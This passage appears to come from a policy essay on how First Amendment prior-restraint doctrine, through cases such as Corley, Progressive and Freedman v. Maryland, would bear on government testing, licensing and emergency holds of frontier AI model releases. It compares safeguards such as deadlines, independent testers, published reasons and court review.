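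None of these cases involved an AI model, and their reasoning fits some releases better than others. Nobody can read a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, the way people read source code. The judges in Bernstein's case said that they were not treating all software as expressive. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study them has a better claim than a company selling access to a model on its own computers. The company could still argue that its customers have a right to receive what the model writes.

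The main reply is that the government may regulate what a product does, even if the product contains speech. A federal appeals court took this view in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech, but they upheld an order against posting it online because anyone could run the program with a few clicks and the order targeted what it did, not any idea it expressed.

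Hacking tests fit this reasoning well, because a rule that held back models able to take over a hospital's network would apply regardless of the opinions those models expressed. A rule about biological weapons is harder to defend, because the danger may lie in instructions that a person reads. The closest precedent is probably the *Progressive* case of 1979, in which a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the judge's order. A rule that required testing a chatbot's political answers, as China's does, would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

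The courts have also set procedural requirements for advance review of speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) was about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court hearing must be brief, and that a judge must decide quickly. Later cases relaxed these requirements for permits unrelated to content, so long as officials follow clear standards and courts can review their decisions.

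If a court applied the stricter rules to AI models, the option in Anthropic's framework that requires the agency to sue would have a good chance of surviving. The July FRONTIER Act would be less likely to survive, because it can keep a company out of court for 45 days and then requires the judge to defer to the Secretary. The survival of a licensing law like the MONITOR Act would depend heavily on how quickly a developer denied a license could get a ruling.

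Requiring tests without giving anyone the power to stop a release avoids prior restraint almost entirely, but requiring developers to publish the results is more open to legal challenge. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and other disputed categories. A developer could argue that its opinion about the risk of a catastrophe is equally disputed. Requiring it to report how many simulated hospitals its model broke into would be much easier to defend as disclosure of a plain fact.

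### What each safeguard would cost

A narrow list of dangers is the best protection against political demands. If the law allows tests only for a few named catastrophic dangers, an official who complains about a chatbot's jokes has no legal basis for delaying its release. But officials may find a danger that the list leaves out. Congress could let an agency add dangers by regulation, with public notice and a confirming vote in Congress. This would take months but wouldn't require a new statute.

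Deadlines make it harder for an official to use delay as leverage, even if nobody can prove the official's motive. But of the safeguards, they reduce safety the most when the testing body is short of staff. A country that adopts a strict deadline should fund the testers from a source that a hostile government can't easily cut, such as a levy on the developers.

Independent testers make it harder for officials to invent a bad result or hide a good one, but they do little to stop an official from reacting unfairly to an honest result. Testers chosen and paid by the developer may also miss dangers that government testers would have found. Anthropic suggests assigning testers at random and paying them from pooled funds, which would remove most of their incentive to please the developer without letting a politician choose them.

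Publishing reasons is less burdensome, and it addresses the complaint in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A company that can read why its competitor was held back can prepare its own model, and can object if officials treat it more harshly. The July FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with details that would endanger security removed. It does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, and those would have covered everything that happened to Fable 5. Attackers would learn little from a one-page summary of a provisional order beyond the fact that a dangerous model exists.

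Court review protects against the widest range of abuses, including officials acting on weak evidence or personal grudges, but judges are slow and few of them understand exploits. If officials had to win a lawsuit before they could stop a release, a developer could publish a model's weights before the court ruled, and no later ruling could recall them. Requiring developers to give officials a few days' notice before publishing the weights of a highly capable model would leave time to ask for a court order.

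The most promising compromise is the one Anthropic's framework offers for emergencies, a government order that lapses unless a court quickly upholds it. With a ten-day limit, officials could hold back the hospital model immediately after a bad test result. The company would lose at most $50 million before a judge ruled, compared with $225 million under the July bill, and hospitals would have ten days to install their updates.
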